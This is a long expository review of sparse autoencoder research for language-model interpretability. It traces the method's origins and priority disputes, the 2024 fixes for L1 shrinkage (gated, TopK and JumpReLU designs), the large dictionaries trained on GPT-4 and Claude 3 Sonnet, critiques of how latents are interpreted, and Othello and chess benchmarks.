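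The notes include failures that would rarely appear in a conference paper. In the February 2024 update, the team described a replacement for the L1 penalty that improved both L0 and loss recovered but made the latents much harder to interpret. They also reported a bug in "ghost grads", their newer technique for reviving dead latents. The bug treated every latent as dead at the start of training, and fixing it made the training loss worse. The team said they did not really understand when or why the technique helped. People outside Anthropic were already using it. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, a forum post from the same month, lists using ghost grads among the most useful advice its author had received from Anthropic and others.

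Such advice can go out of date quickly. The team later added notices to the February update saying that their views on ghost grads and two other training choices had changed, and the January 2025 update has a notice correcting an error in an earlier version. Readers cannot reply on the site, so objections like those Conjecture received under its interim report have to appear elsewhere. The exchange over rare latents took four months and moved from a forum to Anthropic's site. The two groups have also become less separate. Hoagy Cunningham co-wrote a note on training SAEs in the January 2025 update.

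## Who was first, and for what

Several groups can fairly claim to have been first with sparse autoencoders, because the method developed in steps and the earliest known work is different for each. The first step was to describe data as sums of a few elements from a large learned set. Later researchers computed such sums with an autoencoder, applied this method to a language model's activations, and proposed it as a way to undo superposition.

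### Sparse codes for images and words

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field published the work that researchers usually cite for sparse coding. They learned a set of small patterns and described each patch of a natural photograph as a sum of a few of them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) say the result explains why simple cells in the visual cortex respond to the shapes they do. In 1997, Olshausen and Field described the overcomplete case, which has more patterns than the input has dimensions. They were trying to understand the brain, and they found the code for each image by searching for it, without a trained encoder.

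Andrew Ng described a sparse autoencoder in 2011 lecture notes for a Stanford course. His loss penalized a hidden unit when its average activation differed from a target. A unit can meet such a target without being sparse. For example, a unit with a target of 0.5 can output 0.5 for every input. Makhzani and Frey later used a stricter rule that keeps only the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero.

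Researchers in natural language processing applied sparse codes to word vectors, the lists of numbers that programs such as GloVe and word2vec assign to words. In 2015, Faruqui and others used an L1 penalty to approximate these vectors as sparse sums of directions from an overcomplete dictionary. Their loss has the same two terms as the one Conjecture used seven years later, plus a small penalty on the dictionary itself, but their method had no encoder.

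Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, seem to have been the first to use a sparse autoencoder on word vectors. They trained it on 15,000 common words and converted vectors of 300 numbers into codes with 1,000 latents. To test whether a latent had a clear meaning, they took the four words that activated it most, added a fifth from the bottom half of its range, and asked paid online workers to pick the word that didn't belong. Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The test covered 300 randomly chosen latents for each set of starting vectors, and guessing would be right 20% of the time.

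| Starting vectors | Unchanged | Sparse coding (Faruqui and others) | Sparse autoencoder (SPINE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

Subramanian and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty but abandoned it because making it strong enough to produce coherent latents led to poor reconstruction. They noticed that the penalty does not depend on how activity is spread among the latents. For example, with two latents and four words, the activations add up to 4 if one latent has an activation of 1 on every word and the other never fires. They also add up to 4 if each latent has an activation of 1 on two of the words, although only this second code distinguishes any of the words.

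The loss they chose instead includes a version of Ng's penalty. This version squares the amount by which each latent's average activation exceeds a target of 0.15. In the example, the penalty is (1 − 0.15)², or about 0.72, for the code with an unused latent, and 2 × (0.5 − 0.15)², or about 0.25, for the evenly shared code. A further term pushes every activation toward 0 or 1, so a latent can't meet its target by staying weakly active on every input.

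This work on word2vec vectors has most of the parts of a modern SAE study, including an overcomplete dictionary, an autoencoder and a comparison with the original coordinates. But word2vec gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs, so the latents can be used to study a vocabulary but not how a network processes a sentence.

### Dictionary learning on a transformer

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied sparse coding to activations that depend on context. Olshausen, one of the four authors, had also worked on the earlier image research. They started from results on word vectors, in which the vector for "apple", for example, is a weighted sum of dictionary directions for mobile technology (0.22), fruit (0.16), organisms (0.11) and desserts (0.09), with a weight of 0.42 left for everything else.

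Yun and colleagues expected activations in BERT, a transformer with 12 layers, to decompose in the same way. Because each layer adds to the output of the layers below, the researchers learned a single dictionary for all 12 layers, which let them follow a direction from one layer to the next.

One direction came to represent the verb "left", as in leaving a place. At the input to the first layer, it responded equally to other uses of the word, such as the left hand. By layer 4, a simple classifier that read only this direction's activation could separate the verb from the other uses. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 96.5, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech. The classifier needed labeled examples to set its threshold, but the dictionary had found the direction without any.

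They tested another direction, which responds to strings of adjectives, by rewriting a sentence about an album full of "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun" songs. The activation was 9.5 on the original, 9.2 with similar adjectives, 6.2 with neutral ones and 0 on an unrelated sentence. Riggs used the same kind of test on his dollar-sign latent two years later.

Yun and colleagues computed each code with an iterative search instead of an autoencoder, and said the search could take up to 1,000 steps to converge during training. They didn't test whether changing BERT's activations changed its output, so their evidence concerns what the directions respond to, not how they affect the output.

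Later descriptions of this work differ on the dictionary's relative size. Yun and colleagues write that such a dictionary typically has more directions than an activation has dimensions, while Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic call the dictionary undercomplete, meaning that it has fewer. Both could be right if the Anthropic team was counting the dimensions of all 12 layers together, which total 9,216 at 768 per layer.

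### From superposition to the papers of 2023

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), Elhage and colleagues connected this older work to superposition. They proposed dictionary learning as one possible response, alongside building models without superposition and combining the two approaches. That December, researchers at Conjecture showed that a plain autoencoder with an L1 penalty could recover planted features even when there were more features than dimensions.

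This result also had a near precedent in a 2022 study by Whittington and others, which Conjecture's researchers cite. The study showed that autoencoders recover the true factors behind a dataset under constraints that include sparsity. It belongs to research on disentanglement. As Bricken and colleagues point out, researchers in that field typically look for as many factors as the space has dimensions, while superposition requires looking for more. The interim report also cites Olshausen and Field, but it does not mention SPINE or Yun and colleagues.

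Credit for first showing that SAEs work on a trained language model depends on the standard of proof. Conjecture had trained SAEs on such a model by December 2022 but could not tell whether the SAEs had found the model's features. The volunteers posted much better evidence in July 2023, and their preprint appeared 19 days before Anthropic's article.

| Date | Work | Contribution | What it left open |
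|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Olshausen and Field | Sparse coding of natural images | No trained encoder, and no artificial network to explain |
| 2011 | Ng's lecture notes | A sparse autoencoder, which some later papers treat as the first | No application to language models |
| 2015 | Faruqui and others | Overcomplete sparse codes for word vectors, with an L1 penalty | No encoder |
| November 2017 | Subramanian and colleagues | A sparse autoencoder for word vectors | The vectors ignore context |
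| March 2021 | Yun and colleagues | Dictionary learning on transformer activations | No autoencoder, and no test of effects on the output |
| September 2022 | Elhage and colleagues | Dictionary learning as a possible answer to superposition | No trial on a language model |
| December 2022 | Conjecture | SAEs as the answer to superposition, with recovery of planted features | Unclear results on a language model |
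| July 2023 | Forum posts by Riggs and Cunningham | Interpretable latents in a public language model, with scores against neurons | Tests of effects for only one latent |
| 15 September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | A full paper, with comparisons across layers and causal tests | Too few working latents in most MLP layers |
| 4 October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | A large overcomplete dictionary for an MLP layer, with a scrambled-model control | Only one-layer models |

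### How the two 2023 teams were related

Cunningham and colleagues write that Sharkey's work at Conjecture motivated theirs and that they were building on it. Sharkey is also a co-author of their paper. How much Anthropic drew on Conjecture's work is harder to establish.

Trenton Bricken, one of the five core contributors to the Anthropic paper, is the first person Conjecture's researchers thank for comments on their post. He later replicated their toy results. He also influenced their work, since their experiment with noisy inputs followed up a 2022 paper by him and others. The post doesn't name Bricken's employer. The volunteers named Anthropic six months later, in June 2023. Bricken's comments show that he knew about Conjecture's work very early, but they don't show when or why Anthropic began training SAEs.

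Bricken and colleagues write in their introduction that the interim reports "independently investigated" the approach in response to *Toy Models*. This wording means that the forum researchers worked independently of Anthropic, but leaves open whether Anthropic worked independently of them. The related-work section goes further, saying that Sharkey and his co-authors "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning", especially the sparse autoencoder, while Anthropic was exploring this in parallel as one of several approaches. This matches a comment that an Anthropic researcher left under Conjecture's post at the time. The same section mistakenly says that Conjecture studied a one-layer transformer, when the model had six layers.

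Robert Huben, one of the volunteers, compared the two papers three days after Anthropic published. He wrote that both teams had followed the interim report's lead, but that he didn't know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. He hadn't asked the company to check his account, so his claim about Anthropic is an outsider's inference. He also believed that each team had been pleasantly surprised to find the other doing similar work.

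The teams were in contact by the time both papers were out. Adam Jermyn, another core contributor at Anthropic, gave Cunningham and colleagues feedback on earlier versions of their paper, and Anthropic's team thanked the four volunteers for comments. The acknowledgments don't date Jermyn's feedback, but they also list Scott Emmons, who probably commented only after the preprint's release, so Jermyn may have too.

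Anthropic's researchers probably arrived at dictionary learning themselves, since they had proposed it in print before Conjecture's post, and they probably knew about Conjecture's results almost from the start. Those results may have encouraged them to choose an autoencoder over the classic search methods they also tried, but nothing they have published settles this. The two 2023 papers report independent experiments, because the teams studied different models and used different test procedures, although both took their text from the Pile. But the ideas behind the experiments weren't independent, because both groups were responding to the same theory and at least one lead author on each side knew the same early results. The papers' agreement is good evidence that the experiments can be repeated, but weak evidence that two groups would have chosen this method separately.

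Cunningham's later work with Anthropic's researchers has no bearing on who influenced whom in 2023.

### An estimate in months

In his later comment under Conjecture's post, Sharkey estimated that the post had probably given Anthropic's line of research "somewhere between 0.1 to 4 counterfactual months of progress", or about three days to four months. Even four months is modest, since nine months passed between the post and the volunteers' preprint. Sharkey apparently thought that someone else would soon have reached the same point.

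Nobody can check the estimate, because that would require knowing when the same results would have appeared without the post. A dated record of Anthropic's early experiments would help, but it would cover only what the team did after at least one of its future members had read the post. It is also unclear what a month of progress means here, because without the post the volunteers might never have started their project, while Anthropic might have published the same paper on the same day. Sharkey was also judging work he had led, although the low end of his range, three days, was modest.

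Judging by Sharkey's reply, one forum reader who reviewed the post had described it, or the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, as a reproduction of Anthropic's results. Sharkey pointed out that the timing made this impossible. The reader apologized, was "more impressed" as a result, and rewrote the review to say that Anthropic had built on the post. The revised review gets the order of events right, but its claim that Anthropic built on the post goes beyond the evidence, because Anthropic describes the work as parallel.

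### Credit for the earlier language research

In notes to a rap he had written about interpretability methods, the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts argued in 2026 that the older work deserves much more credit. He thought SPINE had the same goals as modern SAE research, years before SAEs became popular. As far as he knew, it was the first use of a sparse autoencoder to understand learned representations of language, though he thought the first sparse autoencoder of any kind might be the one in Ng's lecture notes. Potts had a stake in the matter because he had co-authored a benchmark on which SAEs did badly, and he admitted to some sour grapes about the attention Anthropic receives.

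The citations partly support him. Cunningham and colleagues cite Yun's paper but neither SPINE nor Ng's notes. Researchers in language processing still knew this work in 2020, when *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* applied SPINE to medical vocabulary and credited Ng's lecture slides with introducing sparse autoencoders. But that paper mistakenly describes SPINE as using Makhzani and Frey's autoencoder, although Subramanian and colleagues had adapted Ng's penalty on average activations.

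More recent papers divide the credit differently. Heap and colleagues cite Conjecture's post and the two 2023 papers for the use of SAEs in interpretability. For the autoencoder itself, they cite Ng, Makhzani and Frey, and a 2006 paper by Lee and others, though that paper is about faster algorithms for sparse coding. They cite Olshausen and Field for the original theory and Yun for dictionaries that cover several layers. They don't mention SPINE in their related-work section.

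Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) attribute the method to Ng in *Steering LLMs?*, which defends SAEs as a way of controlling a model's output. Their introduction cites both 2023 papers, but neither the introduction nor their account of the method mentions SPINE or Conjecture. A forum post, like an older paper, can therefore go uncited once there are later papers to cite instead. Two recent papers show that no single citation has become standard, though they are too few to show what the whole field does.

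The best reply to Potts is that the most prominent 2023 paper did credit earlier work. Bricken and colleagues say their work builds on "a longer tradition" of dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders. They cite Faruqui, Arora, SPINE and Yun, and note that SPINE used a sparse autoencoder. The later researchers were also working on a different problem. They were looking for the parts of a computation, and they could test a latent by changing it and watching the model's predictions. SPINE aimed to make a fixed table of word vectors readable without making it less useful to other programs.

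This reply is convincing on priority, since neither SPINE nor Yun proposed SAEs as a remedy for superposition. It doesn't answer the more practical complaint that researchers who overlooked SPINE lost something useful. SPINE had already reported that the L1 penalty does nothing to keep every latent in use, and the volunteers spent part of 2023 struggling with dictionaries full of dead latents. SPINE's intruder test was also available. It used three paid workers per question, none of whom had trained the autoencoder, while the main human ratings in the 2023 papers came from a single co-author.

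## The sparsity penalty's flaw and the larger dictionaries of 2024

Sharkey's later comment under Conjecture's interim report also listed unsolved problems with SAEs, including shrinkage. He expected the L1 penalty to make latents systematically undershoot their correct values, and he mentioned private correspondence in which someone had observed this. A reader who had thought L1 penalties were exactly right for sparse reconstruction worked out the simplest case. Suppose an SAE with one latent has to reproduce the number 2, and its loss is the squared error plus the number it outputs. Outputting 2 gives a loss of 2. Outputting 1.5 gives the lowest possible loss, 1.75, of which 0.25 is the error and 1.5 is the penalty.

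The general case takes only one more step. Let a be the true strength of a feature and h the activation of the latent that represents it. Training minimizes

(a − h)² + λh.

The slope of this loss is −2(a − h) + λ, which is zero when

h = a − λ/2.

If a is below λ/2, the formula gives a negative number, and the lowest loss is at h = 0.

The absolute shortfall is the same at every strength. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 10 loses 5% of its value, a feature of strength 1 loses half, and a feature of strength 0.4 disappears. In this simple case, the feature's frequency doesn't matter, because a token without the feature adds nothing to the loss.

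### Rescaling a finished dictionary

Wright and Sharkey (2024) published this derivation and a fix on the Alignment Forum in February, in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*. They pointed out that statisticians know the same effect from the lasso, a form of regression with an L1 penalty. The lasso selects a few variables and shrinks their coefficients, and one known remedy is to refit the selected variables without the penalty.

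They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on the residual stream at each of Pythia-70M's six layers. At all but the last layer, the copies were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations. This ratio overstates the shrinkage, because a copy can also be shorter when the SAE misses part of the activation. For example, if the activation is (1, 1) and the SAE captures the first coordinate perfectly but has no latent for the second, the copy is (1, 0), which is only 71% as long as the original even though the first coordinate hasn't shrunk.

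The repair gives each latent a scaling factor s_i, so the decoder computes

x' = W_D(s_1h_1, …, s_mh_m) + b_D.

Wright and Sharkey froze the encoder and trained the factors without any penalty. The same latents still fired on the same tokens, so in theory their interpretations did not change. Training the factors reduced the squared error by 6% and removed 16% of the increase in perplexity that the SAE had caused. Retraining the decoder as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%. When they also trained the encoder, far more latents fired because there was no penalty to limit them.

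Most of the damage remained. The untouched model had a perplexity of about 38 on this text. The first layer's SAE raised it to 94, and the better repair brought it down only to 79.

A scaling factor cannot exactly undo a subtraction. If the penalty turns strengths of 1 and 2 into 0.5 and 1.5, multiplying by 4/3 restores the second but leaves the first at 0.67. A reader asked under the post why the missing constant wasn't added back instead. Judging by the post's measurements, one reason may be that the shortfall was not constant. Latents that fired often tended to need larger corrections, with a correlation of 0.79 between a latent's scaling factor and the logarithm of its firing frequency. The one-latent case predicts no such relationship, so it explains only part of what happens when thousands of latents interfere with one another.

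### Gated SAEs

At Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the SAE itself. They released a preprint in April 2024, and NeurIPS published the refereed version that year. They observed that an ordinary encoder does two jobs. It decides which latents are active, which requires a sparsity penalty, and it estimates how active they are, which the penalty distorts. Their encoder does the two jobs separately:

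g = W_G(x − b_D) + b_G

m = ReLU(W_M(x − b_D) + b_M)

h_i = m_i if g_i is positive, and 0 otherwise.

The first line is the gate and the second estimates sizes. Each row of W_M is a positive multiple of the matching row of W_G, so a gated SAE has only two more parameters per latent than an ordinary one. The loss has three terms:

loss = ‖x − x'‖² + λ(ReLU(g_1) + … + ReLU(g_m)) + ‖x − x''‖².

The L1 penalty now applies only to the gate's readings, which do not affect the size of an active latent. The first term cannot train the gate, because an on-off gate has no usable gradient, and the penalty alone would close every gate. The third term therefore measures the error between x and x'', a second reconstruction that a frozen copy of the decoder builds from the gate's positive readings. To lower this error, training has to open the gates that help rebuild x.

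Training with this loss takes up to 50% more computation, so the researchers gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents in the comparison. They tested both kinds on Pythia-2.8B, Google's open model Gemma-7B, and a one-layer model. At many sites in these models, gated SAEs needed half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs to recover the same share of the language model's loss.

They also measured shrinkage in a way that avoids the problem with comparing lengths. They calculated the number by which to divide the copies to minimize the squared error. This number is 1 if there is no shrinkage, as it is for the copy (1, 0) above. Gated SAEs scored close to 1, while ordinary SAEs scored below 1, and their scores fell further as λ increased.

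To find out how much of the gated SAE's improvement came from removing shrinkage, the undershooting that Sharkey described, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze an ordinary SAE for the one-layer model and learned a scaling factor and a shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap with the gated SAE. They concluded that the gated SAE had also learned better directions.

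### Keeping the k largest latents

OpenAI's researchers removed the penalty altogether. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, adopted Makhzani and Frey's rule of keeping only the k largest activations. Their work was public as a preprint by July 2024 and appeared at ICLR in 2025. The encoder and loss are

h = TopK(W_E(x − b_D))

loss = ‖x − x'‖².

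Researchers can set L0 directly by choosing k, without searching for the λ that produces it. But every token then gets exactly k latents, however simple or complicated the token is. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal and would have preferred to fix only the average number per token.

To test for shrinkage, they held the dictionary and the choice of active latents fixed, then searched for the activations that reconstructed the input most accurately. For ordinary SAEs, these activations were higher on average than the encoder's, as the formula predicts, but for k-sparse SAEs they were not. Correcting the activations closed only part of the gap between the two designs, which agrees with DeepMind's result.

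They also reduced the share of dead latents, which had reached 90% in some of their tests. They initialized each encoder row in the same direction as the matching dictionary column, and they added a loss term that uses dead latents to predict what the other latents fail to reconstruct. This term gives dead latents a gradient, so they can recover without the repeated restarts that Bricken and colleagues had used.

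### JumpReLU

DeepMind's next design was simpler than the gated one. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues gave each latent its own threshold, θ_i. With z = W_Ex + b_E, the code is

h_i = z_i if z_i is greater than θ_i, and 0 otherwise

and the loss is

‖x − x'‖² + λ × (number of active latents).

The JumpReLU function comes from a 2019 paper on defending networks against adversarial attacks. A gated SAE with shared encoder directions is equivalent to an SAE that uses this function, so the main change is in the training. Glen Taggart had also tried the function on SAEs in a forum post of 23 April 2024, where he called it ProLU and used a different loss.

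In the one-latent case with a feature of strength a, the loss is λ if the latent fires at full strength and a² if it stays off. The best threshold is therefore the square root of λ, and above it the latent's activation is exactly a. With a = 2 and λ = 1, the activation is 2 instead of 1.5.

A count gives no slope on a single token, since a slightly higher threshold usually makes no difference there. But the average loss over many tokens does change smoothly. Its slope with respect to θ is

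p(θ) × (E − λ),

where p(θ) is the density of the latent's readings at the threshold, and E is the average increase in squared error from switching the latent off there. The researchers estimated this slope from the readings that fell in a narrow window around the threshold. Training raises the threshold when borderline activations save less error than λ, and lowers it when they save more.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared three successors to the ordinary SAE on Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. At the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed the model's activations more accurately than gated SAEs and as well as k-sparse SAEs or slightly better. They had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs. These latents were usually harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary. The work appeared as a preprint in July 2024, and the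 NeurIPS version of the gated SAE paper cites that preprint.

### What a better curve means

These papers made it standard to compare SAEs by plotting loss recovered against L0. Researchers train several SAEs of each design with different values of λ or k, plot each one as a point, and join the points for each design into a curve. By this measure, one design is better than another if its curve is higher at every L0. Bricken and colleagues had already described the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, but the newer papers used it to rank competing designs.

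The height of a curve depends on which part of the model the SAE copies. The DeepMind researchers published the loss of Gemma-7B after zeroing different parts of layer 20. The untouched model's loss was 2.54. The last column of the table shows what an SAE would score if it added 0.02 to that loss.

| Part of layer 20 | Loss when zeroed | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 19.59 | 99.9% |
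| MLP output | 2.69 | 86% |
| Attention output | 2.57 | 33% |

The same damage looks negligible in the residual stream and severe in the attention output, so percentages from different parts of a model cannot be compared. The choice of baseline does not affect which design scores better at a single site. *Jumping Ahead* replaced the percentage with the raw increase in loss, while Gao and colleagues mainly plotted squared error.

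Neither axis measures interpretability, so a better curve doesn't necessarily mean more interpretable latents. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with a separate latent for every possible activation. It would copy each activation perfectly with one active latent per token, which is the best possible point on the graph, but it would reveal no structure.

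Real dictionaries can score better on the graph in less obvious ways. Suppose one latent represents mathematics and another represents algebra, so both should fire on a token about algebra. If the algebra latent's direction also includes the mathematics direction, it can reconstruct the activation by itself, and L0 falls from two to one with no loss of accuracy. The mathematics latent's top examples still seem to be about mathematics, but it no longer fires on algebra. *A is for Absorption*, a later NeurIPS paper, calls this feature absorption and attributes it to the pressure for sparsity.

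Training an SAE to reconstruct its input accurately can also distort its latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with fewer latents than there are true features merges parts of features that tend to occur together. If the SAE has a latent for only one of two such features, tilting that latent's direction toward the other feature lowers the average error. They argue that SAEs for language models almost certainly have too few latents and that the features are almost certainly correlated.

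People did not rate latents from the new designs as much more interpretable than those from the old. In the gated study, 12 raters, all authors or colleagues, judged 342 latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B without knowing which design each came from. They scored each latent 0 (not interpretable), 1 (maybe) or 2 (interpretable). Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The JumpReLU study also found that randomly chosen latents from its three designs were similarly interpretable. Getting the same interpretability with half as many active latents is still useful, because there are fewer latents to read on each token.

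### Sixteen million latents for GPT-4

The largest dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million latents. They trained it on 40 billion tokens of residual-stream activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Only 7% of its latents were dead.

By the usual measure the copies were excellent, with 98.2% of the loss recovered. Like Bricken and colleagues, the researchers thought this measure made the SAE look too good because it compares the copies with zeroed activations. They preferred to measure the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as GPT-4 running on the SAE's copies. This was about 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

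They also measured how the error fell as they spent more computation on SAEs for GPT-4. With C for that computation, as a fraction of GPT-4's own training, the fitted curve was

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084).

The error is measured as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation, so the first term means that 9% would remain however much computation Gao and colleagues used. Halving the second term would take nearly 4,000 times as much computation. They suggested that the remaining 9% might be noise or some structure other than sparse directions. The 9% is extrapolated from a fitted curve, but it matches the worry Cunningham and colleagues had expressed on the forum that perhaps no finite dictionary could remove the error.

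Larger dictionaries generally did better on the researchers' tests of quality, which included whether latents matched known concepts and whether removing one affected only a few output tokens. Increasing the number of active latents made the effects of each one more specific but made the latents harder to describe as simple patterns of tokens. The researchers acknowledged that when they looked at random examples instead of the strongest ones, many latents, especially in GPT-4, still fired on too many unrelated things.

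### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

Anthropic had published its own large dictionaries on 21 May 2024. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) studied the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The article appeared on the company's website, without conference peer review.

The team kept the ReLU and the L1 penalty but multiplied each latent's activation in the penalty by the length of its dictionary direction, so the lengths could vary during training. This does not prevent shrinkage, which Anthropic's April 2024 update had listed as something still to improve.

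Anthropic trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The share of dead latents rose from 2% in the smallest dictionary to 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents. OpenAI's dictionary was half the size of Anthropic's largest but had more working latents.

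Many latents responded to more abstract concepts than the latents in the 2023 one-layer model did. One fired on errors in computer code, such as a misspelled variable or a division by zero, in several programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers raised its activation on correct code, Claude produced a false error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, Claude predicted the output that the code would have produced without the fault. Some latents also responded to the same subject in several languages and in images, although the researchers had trained the SAEs only on text.

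The best-known latent responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers fixed it at ten times the highest activation they had observed, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly ran a version of the model with this change, called Golden Gate Claude. The demonstration is good evidence that the latent's direction affects what the model writes about, because the researchers interpreted the latent from the texts that activate it and then found a matching effect on unrelated prompts. But it used activations far outside the normal range, and it did not test whether steering works better than asking for text about the bridge.

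Claude could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. More common concepts were much more likely to have their own latent. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of living latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion living latents to have an even chance of getting its own. The reconstruction may still represent a concept that has no dedicated latent. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for New York State would together identify New York City.

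### Huben's objections

Robert Huben, who had worked on the volunteers' 2023 paper, welcomed the results but thought they left his main concern unanswered. In a forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, he distinguished between finding features that turn out to be interesting and finding features named in advance, or "called-shot" features. An SAE meant to reveal whether a model has a dangerous goal is little help if it lacks a latent for that goal, however many other interpretable latents it has.

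Huben took 22 latents that Anthropic had listed as relevant to safety in its smallest dictionary and looked for related ones in the largest. He found matches for 7. The 15 without a match included latents for phishing, betrayal and spying on someone without their knowledge. He concluded that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features. The count is only rough evidence. He compared written descriptions and could not have searched 12 million living latents by hand, so he may have missed some matches. A few of the matches he found were also loose, including one between a latent for criminal behavior and a much broader one for offensive or unethical content.

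He also objected to naming latents after their strongest examples. He estimated by eye from Anthropic's graph that fewer than 10% of the bridge latent's activations were strong enough to be reliably about the bridge. According to Anthropic's own automated ratings, the text at a typical token where the latent fired was irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had acknowledged that weak activations were less specific, but repeated the one-layer study's argument that these matter less.

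Which view is right depends on the use. Someone steering the model chooses the activation and can set it as high as needed. Someone using the code-error latent as an alarm must rely on the activations that occur in ordinary text. Huben pointed out that a low threshold would then cause false alarms, while a high one would miss real errors. Templeton and colleagues noted that setting weak activations to zero can make latents more specific with little loss of accuracy. JumpReLU builds such a threshold into training, but the threshold is set to balance accuracy against sparsity, so it may not fall where a latent becomes reliable.

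The search for London boroughs was close to the test Huben wanted, because the researchers chose the concepts before looking for latents. Gao and colleagues ran a broader version with 61 classification tasks, on subjects such as sentiment and language. For each task, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the labels. The best latents did much better than the best coordinates of the residual stream. But they used the labels to choose each latent from thousands of candidates or more, so a good score shows that a useful latent exists, not that anyone could have found it without labels.

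## Tests with known answers and shared benchmarks

Huben had used the phrase "called-shot" features in an earlier experiment, published in March 2024, two months before Anthropic's article on Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers who train an SAE on a language model have no list of its true features to check the dictionary against. Artificial data come with such a list, but Conjecture's SAEs had done well on planted features and then given confusing results on a real model. Board games are a middle case, because a model that learns a game from lists of moves forms its own internal representations, and the rules let researchers calculate the true position after every move.

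### Nine of 180 board features

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained to predict legal moves from transcripts of random games. The transcripts never show the board, but earlier studies had found that linear probes (simple classifiers trained on labeled activations) could recover the board position from the model's activations. The probes worked best when they classified each square as empty, held by the player to move, or held by the opponent.

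Huben trained his own OthelloGPT and a probe direction for each of the three states of each square, 192 in all. He scored each direction by AUROC, which is the chance that a random position with the property gets a higher reading than a random position without it. All but 12 of the directions scored above 0.9, and those 12 were for the four central squares, which are full from the start. He then trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the same layer. Only nine of the remaining 180 directions had a matching latent that scored above 0.9, and all nine latents detected whether a square was empty. This is the easiest property to compute, because a square stays full once played, while the disc on it can change sides repeatedly.

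Readers on LessWrong suspected that details of the experiment had affected the result. Huben's model made illegal predictions 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original OthelloGPT, and he had tied the SAE's encoder and decoder weights. He tried separate weights and earlier layers, which raised his headline figure from 9 to 33. Another commenter reported that a group of trainees under Neel Nanda had trained SAEs of several sizes on the original model and found "extremely similar results". The group had not written them up, and the commenter thought Huben's post made that unnecessary. This suggests that Huben's result was not due to his weaker model, but the comment gave no numbers to check.

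Joseph Bloom raised a deeper objection in the comments. The L1 penalty favors specific latents over general ones, so an SAE might replace a feature A with two latents, one for "A and B" and one for "A without B". No single latent would classify A well, but a combination would. One of Huben's latents fit this idea, since it fired when the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white. Huben agreed this could be happening but thought it supported his point. If a model represents something in a form people understand, and an SAE finds many other interpretable things instead, finding interpretable latents doesn't guarantee finding the ones people need.

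### Chess and Othello at NeurIPS

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied the original OthelloGPT and a similar model trained on 16 million human chess games. They trained over 500 SAEs for each game and checked them against lists of properties of the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess had 768 properties of this kind (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and Othello had 128. They presented the work at an ICML workshop before it appeared at NeurIPS the same year.

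Their first measure, coverage, takes the F1 score of the latent that best detects each property and averages these scores over all the properties. The second, board reconstruction, combines latents. The researchers used 1,000 games to find every latent for which some property was present at least 95% of the time it fired. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property was present whenever any of its latents fired, and compared the predicted board with the real one.

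Suppose four latents each fire on a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, and never fire otherwise. Each one misses three-quarters of the cases, so its F1 score and the coverage for this property are both only 0.4. Together the four latents detect every case, so the reconstruction score is 1. The best SAEs also scored higher on reconstruction than on coverage.

| Measure | SAE on an untrained model | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
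|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

These SAEs captured most of the board, including who held each square, which Huben's latents had almost entirely missed. The measures don't count empty squares, the only thing his nine latents detected. But the information was spread over several latents, as Bloom had predicted, and single latents still fell far short of the probes, so someone who needs one latent for one property would be nearly as disappointed as Huben was. The low scores for the untrained model are also reassuring, because Anthropic's automated scores did not distinguish a trained model from a scrambled one.

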